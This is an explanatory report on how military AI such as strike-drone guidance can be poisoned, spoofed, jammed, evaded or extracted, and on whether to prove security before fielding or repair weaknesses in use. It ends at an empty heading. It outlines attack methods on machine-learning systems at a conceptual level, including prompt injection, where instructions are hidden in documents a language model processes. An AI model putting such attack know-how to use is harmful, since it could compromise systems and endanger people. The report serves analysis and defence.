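# Securing Military AI Against Hacking and Spoofing, and When Narrow AI Is Preferred to Human-Operated Systems

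## How military AI works and where an enemy can attack it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a wartime task that would otherwise need a person's eyes or judgement, such as finding a vehicle in a video feed, keeping a drone on course or sorting intercepted messages. Most of it uses machine learning, in which engineers give a program, called a model, many labelled examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. An enemy can drown out a radio signal with noise (jamming), feed a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as real (spoofing), break into the software (hacking), or change how things look so that the model misreads them. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an enemy can influence it. Hardening a system means changing it so that attacks are more difficult or do less damage.

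A single flight of a small strike drone with automatic guidance illustrates most of this attack surface. Such drones are used daily in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that sell them and the units that fly them, so the performance figures deserve some caution.

### A strike drone from training to capture

The airframe is a first-person-view (FPV) quadcopter, which a pilot flies by watching video from its nose camera. A guidance module goes on the front. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one with a camera and a small computer board. It costs about $50 to $100, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for the study.

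An enemy can attack a drone's AI before take-off, through its training data. ZIR System, another Ukrainian firm, trained its target recogniser on open-source data, and other firms collect footage from their own operations or from social media. Data poisoning means corrupting such material so that the finished model fails in a way the attacker wants, for instance by ignoring one type of launcher. The attacker needs only a route into the data set, such as a public video channel or a labelling contractor, and never has to touch a drone. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a naval version in which poisoned data leave a sonar classifier unable to tell friendly ships from hostile ones.

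An attacker needs closer access to tamper with the software or the finished model, whether through the supplier's code, the update channel, or the device itself in a depot. Ukrainian engineers save time and money by building on open-source computer-vision software, and Russian manufacturers rely on foreign parts. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, counts 705 AI-relevant components from recovered Russian unmanned systems, more than half from companies headquartered in the United States. Each outside supplier gives attackers another place to tamper, though neither country's reliance on them shows that anyone has done so.

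The crew loads the mission before the flight. For a short FPV sortie, this may involve little more than entering a PIN code to unlock the targeting function. A long-range drone carries stored satellite and terrain data and a route, which CSIS puts at more than 1,000 waypoints, planned to avoid Russian air defences. An intruder in the planning computer could alter that route, or copy it so that air defences can be positioned along it.

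The drone has to determine its position in flight. Satellite signals are weak by the time they arrive, so an enemy with a transmitter in range can jam the receiver or, with more skill, spoof it into reporting a false position, all without access to the drone. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of electronic warfare equipment 60 km wide along the border, according to CSIS. Some drones therefore match camera images against stored maps, as Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot and now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

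The pilot also depends on the control link, which carries video from the drone and commands to it. To cut the link, an enemy needs a jammer that covers the right frequencies and is either close or powerful. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 m, and disrupt larger areas with heavy, generator-powered systems. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, displays the signal-to-noise ratio. When this drops towards zero, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed zone. Taking over the link is harder than cutting it, because the attacker has to send commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's. This requires knowing the link's protocol and, if the link is encrypted, having its keys.

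Meanwhile the module runs automatic target recognition on the camera image. The software detects an object of interest, classifies it, for example as a truck or a person, and tracks it from frame to frame. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a system that compares camera images with preloaded examples and then adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. According to CSIS, recognition works at about 1 km on average in combat and at up to 2 km in the best conditions.

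An evasion attack changes an object or an input so that a trained model misreads or misses it. Simple methods, such as inflatable tanks and camouflage, only require control over what the camera sees. Attackers can also compute patterns that exploit a particular model, which is a white-box attack if they have the model itself. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to use a substitute, because an input designed to confuse one model can also confuse another, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) explains.

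A person then usually chooses the target. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a strike on a warehouse at Borysivka, a village near the Russian border, where two other pilots had lost ordinary drones to jamming. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a semi-autonomous quadcopter. The navigator confirmed the building by checking the camera picture against a digital map, and the pilot announced that the target was locked and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee dived and lost all contact with its crew as it neared the ground, but it kept the target in frame and exploded against the outer wall. It was unclear whether the strike hurt anyone.

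Automatic steering over this last stretch is called terminal guidance. The Ukrainian defence-technology cluster Brave1 has tested it in a standard trial in which a drone must fly 2 km, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 m away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six of seven manufacturers passed, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026). Once the drone has locked on, cutting the control link no longer stops the attack, so an enemy has to shoot the drone down or spoil its image of the target. Precision remains modest. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but may miss the thinnest armour.

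Some drones come down without exploding, and whoever picks one up can attempt model extraction, which means copying the model or enough of its behaviour to reproduce it. Engineers can try to read the model off the chip, or, if they only have access to its answers, they can query it repeatedly and infer the rest. VTC News mentions two technical intelligence reports based on a damaged Bumblebee found at the front, and Ukrainian specialists take apart Russian drones in the same way. A PIN code stops the finder from using the targeting function, while encryption protects the software. CSIS reports that opponents can copy hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software delays them considerably longer. Besides revealing the design, a successful extraction also turns a black-box attacker into a white-box one, who can test patterns and decoys in a workshop until something works.

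The common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by NIST, the US standards institute. The report sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's summary lists availability, integrity and privacy as the properties an attacker may try to violate. For the drone, a flood of inputs that stalls the recogniser would violate availability, a decoy that the recogniser labels a tank would violate integrity, and extraction would violate privacy. Jamming the radio is a form of electronic warfare, which is an older discipline, but a military system has to survive both kinds of attack.

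### Error, unfamiliar conditions and enemy action

A drone that dives into a barn instead of a truck may have failed for any of three reasons, which can look identical on the pilot's screen.

The simplest kind of failure is ordinary error, the mistakes a system still makes under the conditions it was built and tested for. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, has a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent, according to CSIS. A commander can plan around a number like that. Reliability, the probability that a system does its task under stated conditions, measures this kind of error.

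A system can also fail, without anyone intending it, when it meets conditions its training did not cover. Supervised learning assumes that the training data represent the place where the system will be used, but Australian Army Research Centre material on robotic systems says this is rarely true in defence. Fog, snow and dense streets all degrade a recogniser. When a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model, and until then the network may not recognise the sound. Engineers call the cause distribution shift. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes on its *SABER* programme page that much of the work on robustness has dealt with this natural kind of degradation.

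Deliberate failure is different because an opponent selects the conditions. Let P(c) be how often a condition c occurs and s(c) the chance that the system succeeds in it. Reliability is then an average:

R = Σ P(c) · s(c)

A hypothetical recogniser identifies every tank except those under one pattern of netting, which covers 2 percent of the tanks in the test, so its reliability is 98 percent. If an enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every tank, the success rate falls to zero even though the software has not changed. The relevant figure against such an enemy is the lowest s(c) among the conditions the enemy can create. Adversarial robustness is how well performance holds up against such an enemy, and a high average is only weak evidence of it.

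A model's weaknesses matter more when many drones run it, because they all share its blind spots. CSIS reports that automatic navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones can do what took eight or nine. If each of two drones succeeds 75 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in about 6 percent of attacks. But if they run the same model, a trick that defeats one will probably defeat the other, as well as later drones, until somebody notices and retrains the model.

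The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, thinks armies almost certainly cannot count on such tricks staying rare in war. An attacker has to calculate and place them with care, but a wartime enemy has the time, energy and ability to do so. Armies also like to send machines where they would rather not send soldiers, into the areas where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. Danks concedes that deception is as old as intelligence work, but he thinks the strangeness of the errors is new and makes them hard to anticipate. Researchers have made an image classifier label a turtle as a rifle, for example, a mistake no human officer would make.

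Researchers ran most of the laboratory demonstrations with complete control over the data, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out. An enemy seldom has that control, so the results support only limited conclusions. Jamming, by contrast, has worked in combat. Skydio, an American manufacturer, designed its older X2 drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed radio frequencies that were adequate for Iraq and Afghanistan, where opponents did little or no jamming. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and shortened its range, which hurt the company's reputation among Ukrainian units.

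Two kinds of trial are meant to catch such problems early. In an operational test, typical users operate the system under realistic combat conditions. In a red-team exercise, a friendly group attacks the system to find its weaknesses.

### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

The drone's recogniser is narrow AI, software trained or built for one limited task. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard speaks of "task-level autonomy" and lists automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and vision-based locking. Ukrainian firms favour small models trained on small data sets because the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

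A general-purpose model can do many tasks without being rebuilt. Large language models, for example, learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. Bondar finds both narrow and general-purpose AI in Russia. Developers there put narrow machine-learning functions on board drones. They also adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for government and military use. These include Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

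Recognisers and language models are open to different attacks because a recogniser takes in pixels and a language model takes in text, which can contain instructions. In prompt injection, which the OECD lists among the attacks on generative AI, an attacker either types a harmful instruction directly or hides it in a document that the model will later process. An attacker who hides the instruction needs no access to the model, only a way to get the document into its input. If the model is open-weight, an enemy can also download the base model for free and start white-box experiments the same day, without having to capture anything.

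### What the person does, and what the person believes

A human-operated system is either a crewed vehicle or a remotely piloted one, which a person steers over a communications link. Automation separates tasks that the operator used to do together. A person may steer, may choose the target and leave the steering to software, or may only supervise a system that does both and keep the power to stop it.

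On a VGI-9 flight, the pilot steers the drone to the area, chooses the target and locks on. The software never picks a target for a person to approve or stop. After lock-on, the pilot can make only small corrections, and only while the radio link works. A supervisor with a veto would depend on the same link and could not use the veto if the enemy jammed it, which is the situation engineers designed the lock for. The choice of target is therefore the last human decision on such a drone that the enemy cannot cut off.

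US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked falls outside the definition. Russia's V2U probably qualifies, because Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted examples found no components for communicating with an operator. Bondar concludes that the drone is likely fully autonomous, though this is not certain because the evidence comes from wreckage and observed behaviour in flight.

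Accounts can differ even about a single weapon. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet, a strike drone in Ukrainian service, can select its own target once inside Russian territory. El HuffPost describes the same drone as using target lock, in which the operator marks the target first, and cites Zhluktenko's view that humans still play a significant part in that choice in every system now deployed. Both descriptions could be true of different software versions or modes. There isn't enough public evidence to tell, and the label "AI-guided" is even less informative.

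Trust is what the operator feels and does, such as whether a pilot switches a function on or flies by hand, while trustworthiness is how much trust the system merits. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, NIST treats security, resilience and robustness as key components of trustworthiness. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, a Ukrainian soldier praises software that finds a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the operator may not see it at all. The soldier's praise shows trust, but it is no evidence of whether the box surrounds a howitzer or a plywood copy, which is a matter of trustworthiness. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand, so it should fall when an enemy starts to interfere, assuming the operator can tell.

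There are three competing views on how armed forces should deal with attacks on military AI. The first is that they should prove a system secure before fielding it. The second is that they should field it early and repair weaknesses as the enemy exposes them. The third is that they should keep a person at the controls, which its supporters favor because they think people notice deceptions that defeat a model. Supporters of the three views disagree about how exposed a system with onboard autonomy remains and how easily an enemy can deceive machine perception. They also disagree about when narrow AI outperforms crewed and remotely piloted systems, what a test can establish about an enemy who adapts, and what operators' trust depends on.

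## The case for proving security before fielding

An enemy who finds a weakness in a weapon's software can often use it many times, so supporters of proof before fielding want armies to look for such weaknesses first, while engineers and testers still have the weapon. The United States has had such a rule since 2012. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in 2023, lists what a weapon with autonomous functions must demonstrate before troops receive it.

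### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's rules on testing and security apply to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as a drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked.

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore have to assume an enemy who adapts but has limited means. The armed services must design any AI on board to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and repeated cyber tests must show that the weapon can survive hacking attempts.

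The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of outside interference or an "unintended engagement". This means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive also requires a weapon to break off an attack or seek operator input if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

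The directive's definition of failure also counts enemy action as a cause, listing cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors and human mistakes. A manufacturer whose drone attacks a plywood decoy of a howitzer therefore cannot excuse the failure by pointing to the drone's good record against real howitzers.

Weapons that select their own targets generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing. The directive also requires reviewers to verify that, once the weapon is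 fielded, engineers can reprogram it quickly and someone will watch for changes in how and where troops use it.

The 2012 directive had stricter wording, with the Department of Defense requiring measures that "will ensure" proper functioning against adaptive adversaries. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the newer phrase "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is arguably also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure how a weapon will perform against an opponent who has not yet chosen a method. Michael Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2023, thought the revision made it easier to build autonomous weapons because it showed developers how to get through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to security and other concerns.

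Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum calls for faster adoption, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", for security tests, and for contract terms meant to stop any company or adversary from disabling or altering a system.

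Statements from the Pentagon do not settle the direction either. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 text is less strict than that, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and providing a way to approve weapons that need no operator input after activation.

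Britain's nearest counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The British rule is broader than the American one because it applies to AI across defence, including software unrelated to weapons. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, much as the directive does, but it does not specify how much demonstration is enough.

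### Why copies make a flaw worse

Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives the fullest version of the underlying argument. He treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage follows, which he calls damage potential. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the system misbehaves before a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement, which gives its operator a chance to notice that something is wrong. A fully autonomous one could, in the extreme case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

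Copies of a model share blind spots, and these matter far more in a large fleet than in a pair of drones. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but rarely all make the same one at the same moment.

Suppose an army has N = 1,000 drones and each has a probability p = 0.05 of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the number lost has

mean = Np = 50

standard deviation = √(Np(1 − p)) ≈ 7

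On most days the army loses between 36 and 64 drones, and it can plan for that by sending a few extra. The chance of losing all 1,000 is 0.05 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose the drones have no independent faults but share one flaw, and there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy finds it and uses it against all of them that day. Then

mean = Np = 50

standard deviation = N√(p(1 − p)) ≈ 218

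The expected loss is the same, but the army now loses all its drones on five days in 100 and none on the rest. A commander who needs 600 working drones for an attack will almost always have them in the first case, but in the second case will have none 5 percent of the time. Buying another 1,000 copies does not help, because they have the same flaw.

Real fleets lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the standard deviation is

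√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With ρ at only 0.1, it is already about 69, ten times the independent figure. Ordinary failures can also be correlated, for instance when fog grounds a whole unit. But fog occurs regardless of military plans, whereas an enemy who has discovered a flaw can wait to exploit it until the morning of an offensive. The 5 percent in the example is therefore a guess about an opponent's knowledge and timing, and a long record without attacks is poor evidence that the probability is low.

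The example also assumes that the enemy can exploit the flaw everywhere at once, but whether it can depends on the kind of attack. A malicious software update could reach the whole fleet overnight. To hide tanks with a pattern, however, the enemy has to paint each one, and the drones' crews may notice the misses before it has painted many. The army loses roughly as many drones as it launches before someone understands what is happening and stops, so the loss again depends on Scharre's time between failure and correction.

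An army could also spread its risk by running four unrelated software versions on 250 drones each. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of being successfully attacked, the mean loss would still be 50 drones, but the chance of losing the entire fleet would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 160,000. The chance of losing at least one group of 250 would rise to about 19 percent, and the army would have four programs to secure. The versions would also have to be truly unrelated, which is hard to achieve when they use the same open-source vision code or when their developers trained them on the same footage.

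### Friendly fire and lost confidence

So far the drones have only failed, but a weapon under enemy influence can also hit the wrong people. Scharre's gravest warning is of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He lists hacking, enemy manipulation of the weapons' behaviour, malfunctions and unexpected interactions with the surroundings as possible causes. He also fears civilian deaths and unintended escalation in a crisis.

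Scharre's 2016 warning was about future weapons. He noted that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, and he did not claim that any fleet had attacked its own side. How far the warning applies today depends on the weapon. A small strike drone carries one warhead and flies for minutes, so deceiving it can cause at most one mistaken strike. An air-defence battery with dozens of interceptors can do far more harm before its crew steps in. Deceiving a weapon is also easier than taking control of it, since an enemy might only need to confuse a drone's recogniser to make it attack a friendly truck.

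The last step of the argument is that troops may refuse to use a weapon that has hit their own side or failed when they depended on it, even after engineers have repaired it. The usual example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If this is right, an army that fields a weapon too early suffers the first losses and also forfeits the benefit the weapon would have brought later.

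In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers would struggle to trust autonomous weapons even without a bad first impression. People can trust a tool simply because it behaves predictably, but Roff and Danks think a truly autonomous weapon cannot earn this kind of trust, since it is supposed to adapt to the changing circumstances of war and so will not be predictable enough. Soldiers would need something closer to the trust they place in one another, which comes from understanding a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions. The ways armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons leave no room for that kind of trust to develop.

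*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, limits its argument to machines that select and engage targets on their own, respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. It describes these machines as probably near-future. A tracker that keeps a marked truck in the centre of the picture does no such planning, and its operator may need it only to be predictable. Security testing contributes directly to trust in such a weapon, because enemy interference could make it unpredictable. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members base their trust in AI partners partly on regulatory oversight, which lends some support to the idea that a visible approval process matters to them.

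### How secure weapons have been in practice

The case for proving security before fielding rests partly on evidence that manufacturers do not already deliver secure weapons. The best-known evidence is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO reviewed Pentagon security tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers had routinely discovered vulnerabilities that endangered the mission in weapons under development. In one case, a team of two needed an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as default passwords and unencrypted communications, and testers often operated undetected.

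Programme officials told the GAO that they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. By the time of its next test, one programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. An army that relied on developers' confidence would have fielded these weapons as they were.

The review covered weapons with networked software in general, few of which would have used machine learning, and it did not show that an enemy had exploited the weaknesses in combat. But an AI-guided weapon has the same passwords, radios and maintenance ports as any other modern weapon, as well as a model, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that programmes had better access to cyber expertise and were testing more. But three of the five contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements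 when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors have little reason to build in protection that the customer did not order.

The GAO examined AI projects specifically in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the agency's survey of officials responsible for ten weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not test any system's security. The results still suggest that a project's plans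 can omit monitoring, which Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons after fielding.

A sharper dispute arose over the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a network meant to give soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders a shared stream of data. Anduril, an American defence company, led the team that built the prototype, with partners including the software company Palantir. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer told colleagues to treat the prototype as "very high risk". According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. An enemy might therefore gain lasting, undetected access. One application had 25 severe vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

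Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Army officials said the team had since dealt with the problems and that finding them was the purpose of the review. Supporters of proving security before fielding can cite the case, because without a review those flaws might have reached a division at war. Their opponents can cite it too, since soldiers were already trying out the prototype and the fixes seem to have taken weeks. No independent test of the repaired version is public, though one would help to decide between them.

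The Pentagon has since adopted a similar principle for the code itself. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any such change to security-critical or safety-critical functions.

### How much proof is enough

Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that people must have confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Few would disagree, but confidence comes in degrees, and requiring certainty would rule out every weapon an army has.

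Scharre denies that certainty is possible. He thinks better design, testing and training reduce the risk, but that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will eventually have accidents, because they have too many possible interactions to check. A strict requirement to prove such systems secure first would therefore mean never fielding them. Scharre does not go that far, and instead asks armies to weigh the risk against military usefulness. He prefers to combine people and machines wherever possible.

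A simple model shows what such weighing involves. Let p be the probability that an enemy makes the weapon fail during some period, H the harm if that happens, and B the benefit of having the weapon during that period compared with waiting. Fielding is worthwhile if pH is less than B, so the highest tolerable probability is

p* = B / H

If two weapons bring the same benefit but a failure of the second would do 1,000 times as much harm, the second has to be 1,000 times less likely to fail. The case for proving security before fielding supports this requirement well. It also supports a stricter standard for shared flaws than the average loss suggests, because losing 1,000 drones on the day of an invasion can be much more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. The estimate of harm, H, has to include that extra damage.

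But the argument doesn't give a value for B. An army at peace may lose little by testing for another two years, while one under attack loses lives and territory with every month of delay, so the same weapon could meet the second army's threshold but not the first's. Testers also have to estimate p for an enemy who is trying to surprise them. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

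*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article on military ethics, reaches a compatible conclusion from the laws of war. Critics say that unreliable weapons endanger the people those laws protect. The article accepts that unreliability limits how, when and where an army may use a weapon, but argues that it does not justify a blanket verdict on autonomous weapons. A recognition system that sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank may be unacceptable in a village but tolerable in a minefield that civilians left long ago.

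An army that cannot show p is low can therefore sometimes lower H instead. It can restrict a weapon to a small area and a short time, as the directive already asks, give each drone a single small warhead, or limit each software version to a minority of the fleet. These measures need evidence too, since a geographic limit that depends on satellite navigation fails if the enemy spoofs the signal. But testing whether a drone stops at a boundary is usually easier than finding every way an enemy might deceive it.

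## The case for fielding early and repairing weaknesses in use

The longer an army under attack tests a new weapon, the longer its soldiers fight with weapons that the enemy has learned to defeat. Supporters of early fielding would rather give those soldiers a new weapon with some weaknesses, then repair the weaknesses that the enemy exposes. Ukraine works this way out of necessity. The Pentagon adopted much of the same reasoning in January 2026, although the United States is not fighting for its survival.

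### Why more testing may not help

Peacetime testers can try only the countermeasures they know about and can reproduce. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the example of the Switchblade, an American drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives at it. Limited early tests left it unprepared for Russian jamming, and it underperformed in Ukraine. Perhaps a better jamming test would have caught the problem, as supporters of proof before fielding can argue, but only if the testers had known what Russian jammers could do, and those jammers kept improving.

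Protections also become outdated. As jamming grew more sophisticated, both armies began to fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot cut off. Senior Ukrainian commanders at first thought these drones too primitive, as they had with the early FPVs, and their hesitation gave Russia an early lead. Thoroughly testing the radio link on an older drone would have done little to help them.

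Delays in fielding equipment can also lead to deaths. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. The vehicles did not involve AI, but the case suggests how large the benefit of earlier delivery can be.

Ukrainian commanders accept imperfect software on these grounds. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. A soldier Steckler interviewed was not worried about technology failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is one soldier's view, and it depends on drones being cheap and plentiful enough to discard.

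Foreign suppliers have learned to work the same way. Several expensive American drones did badly early in the war, but some firms recovered by developing and testing their products at the front. Drones from companies backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have now flown thousands of missions there. Firms stand to profit when armies buy early, however, and those whose products never recovered are less likely to be cited as examples.

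### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made speed official policy in an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race and wants the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk, so it is unclear whether he would also accept a higher chance of successful hacking or spoofing.

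His instruction on testing is also ambiguous. He orders officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things, including test and evaluation, which could mean removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he more likely considers testing itself an obstacle.

A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It cannot waive the operational tests that Congress has written into law, but it could perhaps waive the security tests required by Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy.

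The strategy moves testing into the field. Operators are to try AI tools, give feedback within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One project pairs elite units with technology firms to try out ways of fighting with and against AI, and another develops simulations. New commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of their public release, which leaves red teams little time to attack them first.

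Managers of the leading projects must report every month on how fast they deploy. The published text sets no comparable measure for resistance to jamming, spoofing or hacking, although there is a classified annex. Managers who must report on speed but not on security have a reason to neglect security.

### The repair loop

If Russian crews painted their trucks in stripes and Ukrainian drones with automatic targeting began to miss them, the repair would start with combat footage. A drone already sends video to its pilot, so crews can record it at almost no expense. Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, according to Steckler. If each sent back ten minutes of video, which is an assumption, crews would collect 1,500 hours a day. In less than a year they would have more than the 500,000 hours in the latest driving dataset from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Much of the footage would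 show empty fields, though, and some units lower the resolution of their video to avoid detection.

Next, people have to find the frames that contain striped trucks and label each truck. If a labeller mistakes a plywood copy for a real truck, the model learns to make the same mistake. The enemy can encourage such mistakes by staging scenes for the cameras, which is a form of data poisoning.

American forces would struggle even to begin fielding AI early and repairing it in use, because of how they collect and organise data. The manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for trusted AI, said in 2024 that the Army's data were scattered and unlabelled. A Navy official said the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

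Engineers then retrain the model on both the new and old pictures. Without the old pictures, the model might improve on striped trucks but get worse on plain ones. Steckler describes a similar "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, where training on crash data led to evasive manoeuvres so violent that they caused more crashes. Engineers therefore need to check each new model on both kinds of truck before they release it.

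Finally, units have to install the update. Ukraine flies handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones, and engineers need hours to make changing software work across them. Commanders also have to want the update. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

In Ukraine, the times for parts of this loop are known. Zvook's developers need about a week to record a new drone. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. The two-week figure is for whole systems, so a software update may take less time.

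The value of a repair depends on how its speed compares with the enemy's. Let T be the number of days between enemy countermeasures and R the number of days from a new countermeasure until the repair reaches units. The weapon is then exposed for this share of the time:

exposed share = R / T if R is less than T, otherwise 1

If the enemy changes its countermeasure every 60 days and repairs take 20, the weapon is exposed a third of the time. If repairs take 75 days, the enemy changes its countermeasure again before each repair arrives, so the weapon is always exposed. Adding a two-week check to every 20-day repair would lengthen it to 34 days and raise the exposed share from 33 to 57 percent, so the check would have to catch some serious faults to be worthwhile.

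This assumes an enemy who changes countermeasures on a fixed schedule, but an enemy whose method still works has little reason to replace it. Suppose instead that the enemy starts looking for a new method only when the repair arrives, and needs E days to find one. The exposed share becomes

R / (R + E)

With R at 20 and E at 40, the weapon is again exposed a third of the time. But a repair that takes 75 days now leaves it exposed 65 percent of the time, rather than always, as under the simpler formula. Slow repairs therefore still help, though fast ones are much better.

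### Jamming ranges

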